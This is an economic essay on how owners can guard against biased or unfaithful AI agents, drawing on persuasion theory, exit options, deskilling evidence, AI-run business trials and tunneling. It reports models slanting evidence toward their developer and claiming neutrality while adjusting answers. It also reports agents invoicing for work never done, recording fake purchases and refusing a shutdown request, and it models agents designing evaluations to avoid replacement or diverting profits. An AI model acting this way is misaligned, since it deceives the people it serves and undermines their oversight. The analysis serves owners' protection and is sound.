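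The owner's belief after seeing a test result is called the posterior. If the owner updates correctly, the posteriors must average to the prior. In the example, the owner ends at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is a test that produces it, so the agent can choose the posteriors first and then work out the test.

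Let v(p) be the agent's payoff when the owner's belief is p. The most the agent can get on average is

V(p₀) = max Σ τᵢ v(pᵢ), subject to Σ τᵢ pᵢ = p₀,

where p₀ is the prior and τᵢ is the probability that the owner ends up with belief pᵢ. On a graph, V is the concave envelope of v, which is the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of it. In the example, v is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. The string rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, and at 0.3 its height is 0.6.

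The agent gains from a test only where the string is above the graph. With a prior of 0.45, it could use a test to win approval 90 percent of the time. With a prior of 0.5 or more, it would always win approval without a test, so it would rather not run one.

### Why the owner does no worse than the fallback

The general limit has a short proof. Whatever the agent reports, the owner can still use the fallback. An owner who picks the best action after each report s therefore has

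E[u(best action) | s] ≥ E[u(fallback) | s],

where u is the value to the owner. Now average both sides over all the reports the agent might send. Because the posteriors average to the prior, the right side becomes the value of the fallback before any report. The owner does at least that well on average, however clever the agent is.

In the running example, the fallback is to replace the agents, which is worth 90. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the current agents are faithful and deliver 100, and that otherwise they deliver 80. Keeping them is worth 86 on average, so the owner would replace them without more evidence. The owner should keep them if they are at least 50 percent likely to be faithful. These are the same odds as before, so the agents could design an evaluation that leads the owner to keep them 60 percent of the time. The owner would still get 90 on average, compared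 with 93 from a perfect evaluation.

This limits the average loss to 10, but the loss in a particular case can be much larger, depending on how little the owner would get from unfaithful agents.

| Unfaithful agents deliver | Confidence the owner needs to keep them | Chance the owner keeps unfaithful agents | Loss if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| 50 | 80% | 7.5% | 50 |
| 0 | 90% | 3.3% | 100 |

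The owner gets 90 on average in every row. But most owners have one firm, and a 3.3 percent chance of losing all of it may be unacceptable. Such an owner can count total loss as a loss of more than 100 and demand more confidence before keeping the agents. The proof still holds if u measures what the owner cares about instead of money.

### Agents that can say anything

So far the agent has committed to a test and reported the result honestly. That is realistic if, say, an outside laboratory runs the test, but less realistic if the agent writes a memo. Collina and colleagues treat a model's fixed weights as a commitment, but an owner cannot read the weights to learn how the agent will choose its evidence.

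Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk covers the opposite case, in which the adviser can send any message without penalty, whatever it knows. In the project example, the agent would call every project good, and the owner would learn nothing, reject them all, and again be right 70 percent of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader never gains more from other forms of communication than from a test it has committed to. An owner who reasons correctly will therefore never approve more than 60 percent of these projects.

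Commitment can also help the owner. Suppose the best budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $10 million, only the agent knows the figure, and the agent always wants $1 million more than is best. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the budget and its own ideal. Under cheap talk, Crawford and Sobel's equations allow at most two believable messages, "below $3 million" and "above $3 million". The owner spends $1.5 million after the first and $6.5 million after the second. If the owner believed finer claims, the agent would exaggerate. An agent that always wanted at least $2.5 million too much could not tell the owner anything believable.

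If the same agent could commit to a reporting method in advance, it would reveal the exact figure. A rational owner spends the same amount on average whatever the agent hides, so hiding the figure only makes each budget a worse fit for its project. Owners should therefore prefer reports whose method the agent committed to in advance.

### When the owner misjudges how the agent selects evidence

The proof assumes that the owner knows how the agent selects information, and the agent's best test leaves no margin for error in that knowledge. Suppose the owner thinks the test passes 43 percent of bad projects, but it really passes 60 percent. The owner will still approve every project that passes, but will make the right decision on only 58 percent of projects, which is worse than if they had ignored the agent.

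A mistaken prior does similar damage. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies persuaders and decision makers who start from different beliefs. If only 20 percent of projects are good but the owner believes 30 percent are, an owner who relies on the original test decides correctly about 66 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for rejecting every project.

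*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that AI models select and slant information in ways their users would not expect. Its experiments repeated the same question many times, changing one detail that should not have affected the answer. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

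Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured their developer when the user asked whether language models would lead to artificial general intelligence at any company, and quoted a sceptical tweet that happened to tag one AI company. This can't be defended by saying that the named company was relevant, as it could be for the investment question.

A test about career advice comes closer to Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, because much of the bias came from the choice of evidence. The user had an interesting job and an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asked for relevant research papers. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were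 also more favourable to taking the offer when Anthropic had made it (60 on a 100-point scale, against 53). It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 percent of its answers about an Anthropic offer and 6 percent of those about leaving Anthropic. Most other models almost never mentioned one.

The largest effects came from estimation questions, such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user said that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an answer on the other side would send it to a bad one. Betley and colleagues set the threshold at the model's usual answer, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 58 percent of the time. The Claude models often adjusted their estimates until they crossed the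 threshold, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet.

These results don't support a ranking of the developers, because Betley and colleagues designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first. They describe many of the biases as small, and they measured what models tell people, not what people then believe or do, so an owner can't convert the figures into an expected loss. The results are still good evidence that asking an agent whether it is biased will not reveal how it selects information.

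### Options the owner does not consider

The proof compares the owner's choice only with options the owner has in mind. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority, even if managers still sign off on every decision. Suppose the agents brief the owner only on whether to keep them or run the firm without AI, and the owner forgets that they could be replaced. The owner's guaranteed average then falls from 90 to 60, even if everything in the briefing is true.

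Park also tested whether models change their recommendations when circumstances change, using 20 business decisions with two options each. Meta's Llama was much less able to do so after alignment training than before, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. A recommendation that would have been the same in almost any circumstances contains little information about the present ones, so a rational owner should hardly react to it, however well the agent argues for it.

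The proof also assumes that the fallback will still be available when the owner next decides.

### Owners who update incorrectly

People make systematic mistakes with probabilities, and *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends the envelope method to cover many of them. The extension works whenever the owner's mistaken belief depends only on the prior and the correct posterior. Suppose the owner believes D(p) when the correct posterior is p. If the agent cares only about what the owner does, one draws the envelope of v(D(p)) instead of v(p).

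A common mistake is base-rate neglect, or giving the prior too little weight. One standard formula represents it by raising the prior odds to a power α below 1. Another mistake is conservatism, where the owner moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct belief. De Clippel and Zhang's method gives these results for the project example.

| How the owner updates | Approvals the agent can win | Owner is right |
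|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 60% | 70% |
| Neglects the base rate (α = ½) | 76% | 54% |
| Moves halfway to the correct belief | 43% | 87% |
| Never changes belief | 0% | 70% |
| Believes whatever the agent says | 100% | 30% |

The conservative owner does better than the one who updates correctly. This owner approves only when the correct belief is at least 70 percent, so the agent has to supply a stronger test. Similarly, de Clippel and Zhang find that a customer biased against a product may do better against a persuasive seller. They also prove that no mistake in a broad class is always better or always worse for the persuader than correct updating.

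An owner can get the same benefit without the mistake by committing to a higher bar. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a decision maker who could commit to rejecting anything uncertain would force the persuader to reveal everything. This works only if the available evidence can be conclusive enough to meet the bar and the owner really will turn down a project with a 90 percent chance of success.

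In an AI-staffed organization, it is particularly easy for the owner to treat the same test result reported by ten copies of a model as ten independent pieces of evidence. De Clippel and Zhang show that this mistake has the same effect as raising the strength of the evidence to the tenth power. In the project example, the agent could then pass 92 percent of bad projects and still win approval for everything that passed. The owner would approve 94 percent of projects and be right 36 percent of the time.

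Long exchanges with an agent may add to the problem. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that releasing information in stages doesn't help a persuader when the other person updates correctly, but often does when that person is biased. Reading all the evidence at once is an easy precaution.

### New explanations for known facts

Agents can also persuade without supplying new information. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a persuader who offers an explanation of facts the listener already knows. The listener adopts it if it makes those facts more probable than their own explanation did. The listener doesn't allow for the persuader's bias, or for the persuader having chosen the explanation after seeing the facts.

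In the paper's example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who began with no idea of the chance of success, and assumes it never changed, puts the next company's chance at 57 percent. The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80 percent. This explanation also fits the record better than the investor's assumption, because it gives exactly this sequence a probability of 8.3 percent instead of 1.7 percent. The investor therefore accepts the explanation, although the chance of success had not changed.

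Schwartzstein and Sunderam also prove a limit on what such explanations can achieve:

new belief ≤ prior belief / probability of the known facts under the old explanation.

This limit follows from Bayes' rule. The owner's new belief in a claim equals the prior times the probability of the facts if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the facts under the new explanation. The probability of the facts if the claim is true cannot exceed 1. The overall probability must be at least as high as under the old explanation, or the owner would not switch.

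Suppose the owner starts with a 30 percent belief that a project is good. If the owner's own explanation gave the known facts a probability of 80 percent, no new explanation can raise that belief above 37.5 percent, and the owner rejects the project. If that probability was 40 percent, the agent may be able to raise the belief to 75 percent and win approval.

This protects owners only when the facts are few and unsurprising. Any detailed record is improbable. If sales are equally likely to rise or fall each month, a particular 12-month sequence has a probability of 1 in 4,096, and the formula no longer sets any limit. An owner who will consider any explanation can then end up believing almost anything the prior did not rule out. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that more data helps the persuader if it is open to interpretation, but restricts them if it can be read in only one way. Rival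 advisers may not fix this, since competition favours explanations that fit the past so well that the owner learns nothing from it.

The obvious remedy is to decide how to read the data before seeing it. An experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests that this works on AI models too. They asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities. Without tools, how often GPT-5.5 picked an activity correlated at 0.82 with how much it had said it liked that activity. Access to a precise clock reduced the correlation to 0.53. The model often read the time before deciding which readings would count for which activity. With a coin flip, where heads naturally means the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14.

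### Testing whether the owner is well calibrated

The limit applies to an owner whose beliefs, after hearing from the agents, match how often things turn out to be true. An owner can check this by keeping a log. Before reading each report, the owner writes down the available options, the standard for approval and how to interpret each possible result. After reading it, the owner adds a probability to the log. Later, the owner compares the logged probabilities with what happened.

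In the project example, about half of the approved projects should succeed. For the owner in the table who neglects base rates, only about 40 percent would. Chance alone moves the success rate by about 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 approvals, so the owner needs closer to 200 to be fairly sure of the difference. The owner should also go ahead with a few randomly chosen rejected projects, if they are cheap enough, because otherwise nobody will learn whether the rejections were right.

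Calibration on average can hide errors that cancel out, so the owner should also compare the total value of these decisions with what the fallback would have produced in the same cases. An owner who does clearly worse than the fallback over a few hundred decisions does not have the protection that the proof describes. To find out why, the owner can reuse the paired tasks from the cross-vendor test, in which the two versions of each task differ only in who gains. If the agent's conclusion changes from one version to the other, the difference shows roughly how much the owner should have discounted the report.

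A good record on everyday projects is weaker evidence about the rare decisions that matter most. Suppose faithful agents would deliver 100, unfaithful agents would deliver nothing, and replacing the agents is worth 90. The owner should then keep them only when at least 90 percent sure that they are faithful. If the owner feels 90 percent sure but is right 85 percent of the time, keeping them is worth 85 on average, which is less than replacing them. The owner would need about 200 such decisions to notice the error, and may face only one a year.

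For those decisions, an independent source of information is more useful than better calibration. Suppose the owner in the project example has a private check that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. If the agent does not know about the check and keeps its old test, the owner can use the check on the 60 projects that pass and make 88 correct decisions instead of 70. An agent that knew about the check would redesign its test to reduce that number to 80, but could not reduce it further, because the owner can always ignore the agent and rely on the check alone.

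## Valuing the option to run without AI agents

An owner who can't find a better agent can still run the firm without agents and earn 60 in the running example, which limits the loss to 40. But the 60 is a forecast that depends on what competitors do.

### How competition lowers the value of exit

Suppose that without AI agents the firm would take in 30 a year and spend 24, mostly on wages. The profit of 6 a year is worth 60 at a discount rate of 10 percent. Competitors then use AI agents to cut their prices, and the firm has to match those prices. Faithful agents would cut the firm's costs as fast as prices fall, so its faithful value stays at 100. Without agents, the firm would still have to spend 24 a year.

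| Prices | Yearly profit without agents | Value of exit | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 6 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 percent lower | 3 | 30 | 70 |
| 20 percent lower | 0 | 0 | 100, or 75 if the assets would still sell for 25 |

A 10 percent fall in prices halves the value of exit because the firm's profit margin without agents was only 20 percent. If the agents still deliver 95, the owner earns as much as before, so the firm's accounts do not show that exit has lost value.

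### An adoption game between two firms

Consider two identical firms that sell to the same customers. A firm that uses AI agents is worth 90 to its owner, whether or not its rival uses them. A firm without agents is worth 60 if its rival has none either, and 30 if its rival uses them.

| Value to the owner | Rival has no agents | Rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no agents | 60 | 30 |
| Firm uses agents | 90 | 90 |

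An owner gains 30 by adopting if the rival doesn't adopt and 60 if it does, so both firms adopt. Each firm is then worth 90 instead of 60, but its owner would now get only 30 from exit. Each firm's adoption lowered the other's fallback, and neither owner had any reason to count that harm when deciding.

This matters if the agents later cost their owners more than the 10 they cost at first.

- While the loss is below 40, using agents pays whatever the rival does.
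- Between 40 and 70, each firm does best to copy its rival. Both would be better off without agents, but an owner who gives them up alone gets only 30.
- Above 70, exit pays even for a firm that does it alone.

Suppose the loss grows to 60. Each owner now gets 40, less than the 60 they had before either firm adopted. Neither exits, because an owner who exits alone would get only 30. If both stopped on the same day, prices could recover and each firm would be worth 60 again. With fifty firms instead of two, a single exit would hardly affect prices, and a joint exit would be much harder to arrange.

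The trap is weaker where firms compete less directly. A firm with loyal customers or regulated prices would keep more of its exit value after its rivals adopted AI agents.

### Would owners drop agents they cannot hold to a contract?

In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Carlier and Davidson credit the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the argument that people would soon stop using AI agents if nobody could enforce contracts with them. They conclude that where people use AI agents, contracts with them are probably enforceable.

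The adoption game can be used to test this. Suppose unenforceable contracts create a probability p that the agents take everything before the owner can react, and that otherwise the agents deliver 90. Using them is then worth 90(1 − p) on average. The first firm to adopt would get 60 without agents, so it should accept any risk below one in three. A firm whose rival has already adopted would get only 30 without them, so it should accept any risk below two in three, and its owner could keep the agents even knowing that no court would help.

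The claim is therefore reasonable for the first firms to adopt AI agents and much weaker for those that follow. Carlier and Davidson come close to saying this in a footnote. They expect principals to accept a significant risk of catastrophe if competition is strong enough, perhaps in wartime, even when humanity as a whole is worse off.

The calculation assumes the owner cares only about average outcomes. Someone with all their wealth in one firm would stop sooner. Shareholders who own small parts of many firms might not, although spreading their money protects them less if those firms use the same agents and could fail together.

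### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers or members can respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and press for change, which he called voice. People who can leave easily have less reason to complain, but their complaints carry more weight because they might leave.

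One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway lost its most demanding critics. Public money made up for the lost revenue, so managers had little reason to worry about losing customers.

The owner of an AI-staffed firm uses voice when they ask a vendor for complete logs or tell agents to stop a practice. A vendor that expects to lose the account if it refuses will probably agree. If exit has fallen from 60 to 30, the vendor can refuse much more before the owner would leave. The Nigerian example also suggests that the firms with the best fallbacks will leave first, and the vendor had the most reason to take their complaints seriously.

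### What happens when institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about whole societies in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to do the work. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that reason weakens, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce itself, and think it could become permanent.

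Something similar could happen inside a firm. Employees can refuse an order, resign or report a crime, so managers who need them have to take some account of what employees will tolerate. An owner who replaces the staff with agents saves on wages but loses this check on management.

Tom Davidson, who worked with Carlier on the earlier review, raises several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People who lose their wages can still own capital, and if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners. He expects economic power to become much more concentrated, but among humans. He also doubts that the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost power themselves, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either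 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The argument about capital does little to reassure the owner of an AI-staffed firm, because it depends on the owner's AI systems investing loyally. Davidson explicitly makes an exception for sabotage by misaligned AI. Ownership can also become a formality. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it.

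His point about coordination is stronger. A few dozen people who all see the trap may well be able to leave it together, but thousands of competing firms would find that much harder.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, has a different complaint, that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, and so describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organize while employers and governments still need them. In the adoption game, such a movement might win a law that made all firms exit at once. Jedlička shows only that forecasts should allow for opposition, not that it would succeed. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through. In the game, every firm could choose freely and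 still go through, because staying behind alone is worse.

Davidson also argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they appear, with better information than they have now. That is true only if people can still do without the AI systems then.

### Evidence that unaided skill declines

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the loss of skills clinicians already had, because automation leaves them less independent practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where some doctors now use AI that marks possible growths in the live image. A standard measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

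Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish centres and published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the data covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for other factors.

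This result is worrying, but the design is weak. Nobody assigned examinations to AI at random, and the periods were short. Differences in patients or season may have affected the result. Doctors might also have used AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas and examined easier cases without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) uses a prospective trial, which is a better way to separate these explanations.

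If the decline is real, it matters to owners for two reasons. First, it was a relative fall of about 21 percent within a few months. A firm that took in 30 a year without agents and spent 24 would lose its whole profit if its staff produced 21 percent less. Second, it happened even though the doctors still did about 34 unaided examinations each, on average, in the three months after AI arrived. Occasional practice may therefore not be enough to preserve the value of a fallback.

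### How well AI agents run whole businesses

An owner who stops using AI agents gives up little if the agents were not earning much. This is still largely the case when agents run whole businesses.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that the research company Andon Labs published in December 2026, in which three leading models started real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a web browser and the ability to create further agents. The models could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to deliver within 24 hours.

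All 15 businesses lost money. The losses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to $2,742, about 18 percent of the starting capital, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra lost the least, an average of $89, and sold nothing. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203. Neon lost an average of $256. Faisal reports that Fable turned 1.7 percent of ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people.

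Most new businesses run by people would probably lose money in their first 77 hours too, so the test shows less about long-run profits than its headline suggests. Other short trials had similar results. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and 72 hours, and none earned anything, although one sent strangers invoices for work it had not done. In an earlier trial, described in the company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, GPT-5.6 Sol ran an existing phone app for 24 hours. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, but the app made no new revenue.

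*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested management over a longer period. A model runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. Many consequences arrive weeks later, and the model has to use sales records and social media to infer what customers want.

Only three of the 16 models finished any of their three attempts with more than $1 million. Claude Fable 5 did best, with $12.6 million, but went bankrupt in one attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice. A simple set of fixed rules, with no language model, made $15.8 million. This is a small example of exit, in which an owner does better by using a simple routine instead of agents. However, Chen and colleagues chose the rules by trying many versions in the same simulation,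 an advantage the models did not have. The test is also from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

Agents are better suited to simple businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average. The company also runs a real vending machine at Anthropic's office. In June 2026, its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that he didn't think people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He said vending was zero years from full replacement, a company like Walmart perhaps two, and health care perhaps five.

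His company sells the idea of AI-run businesses, so this claim needs some discounting. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a newspaper's account of an Andon Labs shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. It also describes an earlier AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its stock. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested another Andon Labs agent, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It also refused one journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The refusal may have been correct, since the journalist did not own the business, but an owner should check that the agent obeys the same request from them.

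The most encouraging results come from companies that already had customers. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the start-up Skyfall bought three small online businesses and put a network of agents in charge. One business's monthly revenue has risen by 127.7 percent, another's is 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the third is too recent to judge. The figures come from Skyfall and cover revenue, which can rise while profit falls. A human owner approves the most important decisions, so these firms have kept some of what they would need to run without agents.

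Together, the tests suggest that most owners could still give up fully AI-run management at little cost, and might even gain. Vending machines are a possible exception. But this could change quickly, so an owner who estimated the value of exit a year ago should estimate it again.

### Where giving up AI is already expensive

The situation is different for single functions. Chen and colleagues contrast running a company, which is difficult, with short, well-defined tasks such as software engineering and customer service, at which agents are becoming proficient.

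The coding studies discussed earlier give a rough idea of how much output a company would lose by giving up AI. He and colleagues estimated a 1.46-fold rise in accepted code changes, and reversing it would cut those changes by about 32 percent. Demirer and colleagues found a 30 percent rise in software releases, and reversing it would cut releases by about 23 percent. Both figures assume that developers can still work as well without AI as they did before. They would be too low if developers' skills have declined or the company has let some developers go.

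They also leave out the code that agents have already written. An owner could easily find a person to replace an AI chief executive and still be unable to exit, because nobody on the staff understands the software that takes the orders. The value of exit for the whole firm depends on the essential function that people would find hardest to take back. That value can therefore fall a long way without anyone deciding to put AI in charge of the firm.

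### Keeping the option alive

An owner can slow the decline in three main ways.

1. Hold drills. Choose one function without warning, cut off the agents' access for a day or two, and record what stops working and how much people produce. Staff who know the date in advance will ask the agents to prepare for it.
2. Keep some people who can do the work, and give them real work to do without AI every week. The colonoscopy results are a reason to measure their unaided performance regularly instead of assuming that practice has preserved it.
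3. Maintain manual procedures that people have written and used, with paper or offline copies of customer lists, contracts and passwords. A manual that an agent wrote and nobody has tried is worth very little in an emergency.

Some invented figures illustrate what this might cost. The firm earns 10 a year with agents and would earn 6 without them at the old prices, so with 250 working days in a year, each day without agents costs 4/250. Six drill days a year therefore cost about 0.1. Two specialists who could train a larger team might cost another 0.3. If the total of 0.4 a year continues indefinitely, its present value is 4 at a discount rate of 10 percent.

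Suppose exit is impossible without these measures, so an owner who skips them would have to sell the assets for 25. Whether the measures are worth 4 depends on how likely the owner is to need a fallback and on how competitors have affected prices.

| Prices | Exit with the measures | Fallback without them | Gain if the owner needs it | Measures pay if the chance of needing it is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
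| As before | 60 | 25 | 35 | 11% |
| 10 percent lower | 30 | 25 | 5 | 80% |

At the old prices, the option to run without agents is cheap insurance. Once competitors have cut prices by 10 percent, it is a poor purchase for almost any owner, even though the agents are no safer than before. Drills and retained staff preserve the firm's skills, but a firm running without agents would still have to sell at the lower price. Competition also makes the yearly cost harder to afford, since a rival that skips the drills can charge slightly less.

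If a rule made every firm pay the 0.4, none would gain an advantage by skipping it, and all would keep the ability to exit together, which is worth 60 to each. The rule would probably have to come from a regulator, because an agreement among competitors to give up a cheaper method and let prices rise could break competition law. Until a regulator acts, an owner in the second row of the table may be right not to pay for the measures, but should then stop counting on exit and treat the limit on the loss as 75.

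## Estimating how much insiders can take: the evidence from tunneling

In the running example, an owner who can neither replace the agents nor do without them could lose 75, or all 100 if the assets fetch nothing. In practice, people who controlled companies in Bulgaria and Russia in the 1990s sometimes took nearly everything, and they didn't need unusual intelligence to do it.

### How tunneling works

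Tunneling is the transfer of a firm's assets or profits to those who control it, at the expense of its other owners. The word comes from the Czech Republic, where insiders emptied companies as if through an underground tunnel. *Tunneling* (Johnson, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2000) describes two groups of methods.

- Some methods move value out of the firm. The insider has it sell goods cheaply to a company he owns, or guarantee that company's loans, so that the firm pays if his company fails.
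- Others leave the assets in place and raise the insider's share of them. In a dilutive share issue, the firm sells him new shares for less than they are worth. In a freezeout, he forces the remaining shareholders to sell to him at a low price.

Much tunneling is legal, even in countries with good courts. In one French case, the family that controlled a company called Peronnet set up and owned a second company, which built a warehouse and leased it to Peronnet. A minority shareholder sued. The court sided with the family because Peronnet had benefited from the warehouse, and did not ask whether the rent was fair. An AI agent that buys all its computing from one favoured supplier could likewise defend itself by showing that its company benefited from the computing.

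### A model of diversion

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, model an insider who owns a share a of the firm and diverts a fraction s of its profits. Diversion costs him something, because he has to set up intermediary companies and take legal risks. In the version with a simple solution, this cost is ½ks², where k is higher in countries whose laws protect shareholders better. As a fraction of profits, the insider receives

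a(1 − s) + s − ½ks².

The terms are his share of the profits he leaves in the firm, the profits he diverts, and the cost of diverting them. Another dollar of diversion gains him only 1 − a, because he would have received a of that dollar anyway. He stops when this gain equals the extra cost, ks, so

s = (1 − a)/k,

or everything if the formula gives more than 1. AI agents normally own no shares in the firm they work for, which makes a zero.

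| Cost of diversion (k) | Insider owns 20% | Insider owns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

The cost of diversion matters much more here than the insider's stake. At k = 4, giving an agent 20 percent of the firm would reduce diversion from 25 to 20 percent of profits. Raising k from 4 to 5 would have the same effect without the owner giving up any shares.

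The insider gains less than the others lose. When k is 4, an agent with no stake takes 25 of every 100 in profit but spends 12.5 of that getting the money out.

La Porta and colleagues tested the model on 539 large firms in 27 wealthy economies, each with a shareholder who held more than 10 percent of the votes. Investors valued firms more highly, relative to their assets, where the law protected minority shareholders better and where the controlling shareholder owned more of the firm. Both findings fit the model, although countries with good shareholder law differ from the rest in many other ways. Evidence of how high s can go has to come from places where k was close to zero.

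### Bulgaria after mass privatization

In 1998 more than 1,000 Bulgarian companies joined the stock exchange after the state had auctioned them off. *How much value can blockholders tunnel?* (Atanasov, 2005) uses prices from those auctions to estimate what buyers paid for control. It concludes that, without legal constraints, majority owners extracted more than 85 percent of a firm's value.

Suppose a firm is worth 100 and its majority owner holds 51 percent. He takes 85 and then receives 51 percent of the remaining 15, for a total of about 93. The other shareholders, who own 49 percent, get about 7. Each further percent of the shares would bring him only 0.15, so he has little reason to buy more than he needs for control. Consistent with this, Atanasov found that stakes clustered at 51 percent.

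Stock prices implied smaller losses. Majority-owned firms traded at discounts of only 40 to 60 percent, perhaps because investors hoped for better laws or because the firms used for comparison were also at some risk. The 85 percent figure is therefore better evidence of what a controlling owner could take than of what shareholders lost in a typical firm.

*How Does Law Affect Finance?* (Atanasov, Black and colleagues, 2010) shows how insiders took value from minority shareholders. Of 822 privatized firms, 560 either issued a large number of new shares in a single year or left the exchange between 1998 and 2003. Most of those that left stopped being public companies without offering minority shareholders anything.

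The share issues could be nearly as damaging. In December 2000, shares in Sofarma, one of the most heavily traded Bulgarian companies, cost about 13 lev. The company announced that it would issue 536 new shares for every 100 existing ones, at 1 lev each. Together, 100 old shares worth 1,300 lev and 536 new ones sold for 536 lev would be worth 1,836 lev, or about 2.90 lev each. A shareholder who bought none of the new shares would therefore lose about 78 percent, without any asset having to leave the company.

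### Russian oil companies and share prices

Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had hoped that rapid privatization would revive Russian industry. By the time they wrote *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), they had come to believe that it leads to massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders unless a country can already police such behaviour, which Russia could not.

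One of their examples is the oil company Yukos, which reported revenue of about $8.60 per barrel in 1996, roughly $4 less than they think it should have received. The missing $4 is about 32 percent of the revenue it should have received, but the share of profit could be much higher. If a barrel cost $8 to produce and deliver, the $4 would be 87 percent of the profit Yukos should have made.

*The Corporate Governance Behavior and Market Value of Russian Firms* (Black, 2001) compared the market value of 21 Russian companies with estimates of what they would be worth if they were Western. An investment bank had ranked the companies by how badly they might treat their shareholders, and moving from the worst ranking to the best predicted a 600-fold increase in the ratio of actual to Western value. If the best company traded at its full Western value, the worst would trade at less than 0.2 percent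 of its own.

That figure comes from 21 companies at one date, so it can't be precise. Analysts may also have ranked companies lower because their shares were cheap, and political risk and the 1998 financial crisis also depressed prices. The link between governance and value persists in later data that follow Russian companies over time, but the 600-fold difference doesn't measure how much insiders stole.

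Scholars also disagree about the businessmen who ended up in control. In *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, Treisman (2010) re-examined the scheme through which a few of them acquired stakes in major companies in 1995 and 1996. He agrees that its execution looked corrupt but thinks most of the other conventional wisdom about it is wrong. These businessmen's companies later performed far better than comparable state-owned ones, so insiders who can take everything may still build the company up, at least when they own a lot of it.

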